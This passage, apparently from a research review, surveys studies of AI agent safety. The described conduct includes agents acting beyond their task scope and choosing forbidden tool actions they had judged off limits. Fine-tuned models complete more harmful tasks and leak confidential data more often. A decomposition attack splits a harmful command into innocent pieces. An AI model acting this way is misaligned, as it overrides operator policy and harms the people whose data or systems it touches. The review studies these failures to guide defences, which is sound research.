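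Asking first didn't seem to reduce task completion much. Agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and between 69.9% and 73.5% in the others. The OpenHands figure may be too high, because the researchers excluded its runs that timed out, and some of those could have been stalled tasks. Asking first can't explain every difference, since Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope five times as often in Claude Code as in Codex CLI, and both are permissive.

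Safety training can't explain a gap between two runs of the same model. An operator who saw a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands and attributed it to the model's restraint would see a much higher rate after moving the model to Claude Code.

### Judging an action unsafe and choosing it anyway

An agent may judge an action to be off limits and still take it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three open-weight models with between 24 and 32 billion parameters. Each scenario came in two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it was given the same facts and chose its next action from a list of tool calls.

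In 60 scenarios, the action would work but the stated policy forbade it. Qwen3 judged the action correctly and still preferred it in 16 of them, Mistral Small in 35 and Gemma 3 in all 60. These preferences were calculated from the probabilities that each model gave to the options, and no model carried out an action. Gemma's result is so extreme that the test format may have favoured the forbidden option.

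The evidence suggests that information about the danger is still present in the model's internal state when it moves from judging actions to choosing one, so a loss of that information is probably not the explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell permitted from forbidden actions using the model's internal state while it was judging. The classifier still worked fairly well on the internal state while the model was choosing an action, scoring between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

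The models had the information internally, but it had little influence on their choice of action. The researchers could push a model's verdict strongly toward BLOCK by altering its internal state in one direction. This alteration had at most 4% as much effect on the model's choice of action as one designed to change that choice. Putting the word BLOCK in the prompt, however, strongly changed the choice in all three models. An outside reviewer's written verdict might therefore influence an agent more than the agent's own unstated recognition of the danger.

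These results weaken the argument that an agent trained to recognise harm will refrain from it. In PropensityBench, too, models nearly always identified the forbidden tool when asked and often used it anyway. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* reports a similar gap between what Llama 3.1 70B said and what it did. The model never endorsed breaking a $1,000 transfer limit in conversation, but with a working transfer tool it broke the limit or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was phrased.

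Avoidance has the same problem, since an agent could judge it unwise to open a settings file and open it anyway. Avoidance is more reliable than restraint here only if the agent takes the safe route by default, without a judgement each time. Training in ethical reasoning may still be useful despite the gap between judgement and action, since Kutasov and colleagues' advice data did change what Sonnet 4 chose. None of these studies of the gap tested the same model before and after safety training, so they can't show whether such training narrows it.

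### After more training

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, to make it better at a particular job. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained small models on examples of harmless agent tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 61.9% of the harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%.

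The model completed more harmful tasks after the training because it was more capable as well as more willing. Its success rate on harmless web tasks also rose, from 2.4% to 22.4%, and it completed 67% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, up from about 35%. By Kitagawa's formula, about 12 points of the 38-point rise in harmful tasks completed came from fewer refusals, and the other 26 came from greater success on the tasks it took on. This split is rough, since the tasks that the model stopped refusing may be harder or easier than the rest.

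The role of skill is clearer in two other models, GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. After the training, both refused slightly more harmful web tasks, but GLM-4 9B completed twice as many as before and Qwen2.5 7B four times as many. On coding tasks, refusals fell in all five models tested, though for GPT-4o-mini only from 40% to 37%.

Llama's lost refusals were easy to restore. When the researchers made every response begin with "I can't", the model refused every harmful web task. But the opening words also made it refuse harmless tasks, and its success on those fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

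This experiment concerns malicious requests, so it doesn't show whether an agent doing legitimate work would still decline a harmful shortcut. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It used scenarios from the same family as Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which the opportunity to do harm is fixed. Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before extra training and in 15.5% after training on harmless examples of tool use, so p itself rose. The model scored zero on separate tests for scheming both before and after this training, so the damage was not general.

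Plaut found much less erosion, with 84% of a safety gain remaining after later helpfulness training, but both stages of training in that study drew on the same set of risky tasks. In the other two studies, the later training examples contained nothing for an agent to decline. Restraint may last better when later training continues to call for it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

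Neither study of harmless training measured avoidance. In the earlier two-step model, avoidance might be more fragile than better choices. If later training rewards finished tasks and no longer penalises harm, d is zero. The gradient for entering the risky situation becomes q(1 − q)v, which is positive, so the agent learns to enter more often. The gradient for the harmful choice becomes zero, so p stays the same unless the harmful action helps to finish the task. B's advantage would therefore wear away while A's would last. But the rise in leaking shows that p can increase even when the new examples contain no harmful choices, so the model leaves out something important about how restraint erodes.

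### New tools and new permissions

An operator may give an agent new software, or wider access within the software it already uses. Either change tests avoidance, because a route that avoids the old dangers may not avoid the new ones. Suppose B has learned to run the rebuild script without opening the settings file. If the operator then lets the script connect to production, B's usual route contains an opportunity to do harm that it didn't before, so B's q rises even though B hasn't changed.

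There appears to be no published test of whether the avoidance agents learn in training lasts when they get new tools or permissions. Yang and colleagues came closest to teaching agents a safer way to do tasks, by rewarding them for finishing with low-access tools, but the agents may have learned only to retry.

The closest evidence on new tools concerns restraint. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a harmful instruction into innocent-looking pieces. For example, an attacker asks for a function that returns a deletion command, then for one that returns the folder to delete, and finally asks the agent to combine and run them. The researchers trained an add-on that reads the episode so far and adjusts the model's internal state before each action. They trained it with one kind of tool, and with eight other kinds the attacks succeeded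 less than 7% of the time.

That is encouraging for restraint, because the add-on apparently responds to what a series of steps would accomplish rather than to particular tool names. But it leaves the model unchanged. The requests also came from attackers, and an agent that finds a stray password during legitimate work faces a different decision.

*Toolcompass* (2026) gives some indirect reason to doubt that avoidance would carry over as well. It found that after GRPO training, agents' internal representations grouped tool calls mainly by application rather than by what the tools do, which gives an agent little basis for applying its experience to unfamiliar tools. The study is about skill rather than safety, but if the same holds for safe habits, an agent that has learned to leave one program's settings file alone might not recognise the equivalent file in another.

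An experiment could test this directly. The evaluator would train an agent to take safe routes with one set of tools, and then change one thing at a time:

- new tools with the same functions, and a safe route that still works;
- the same tools, with wider permissions that put an opportunity on the usual route;
- the same tools, with the password printed in the error message so that no route avoids it.

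In the first version, the evaluator would measure q and the number of finished tasks. If q stayed low and the agent finished as many tasks as before, it would have learned something general about safe routes, but if q returned to its old level, it would have learned only where one danger was. In the other two versions, the agent can hardly avoid the opportunity, so the evaluator should focus on p. The untrained agent should face the same three changes, because new tools could make any agent work less well, and it may then meet fewer opportunities because it gets less far.
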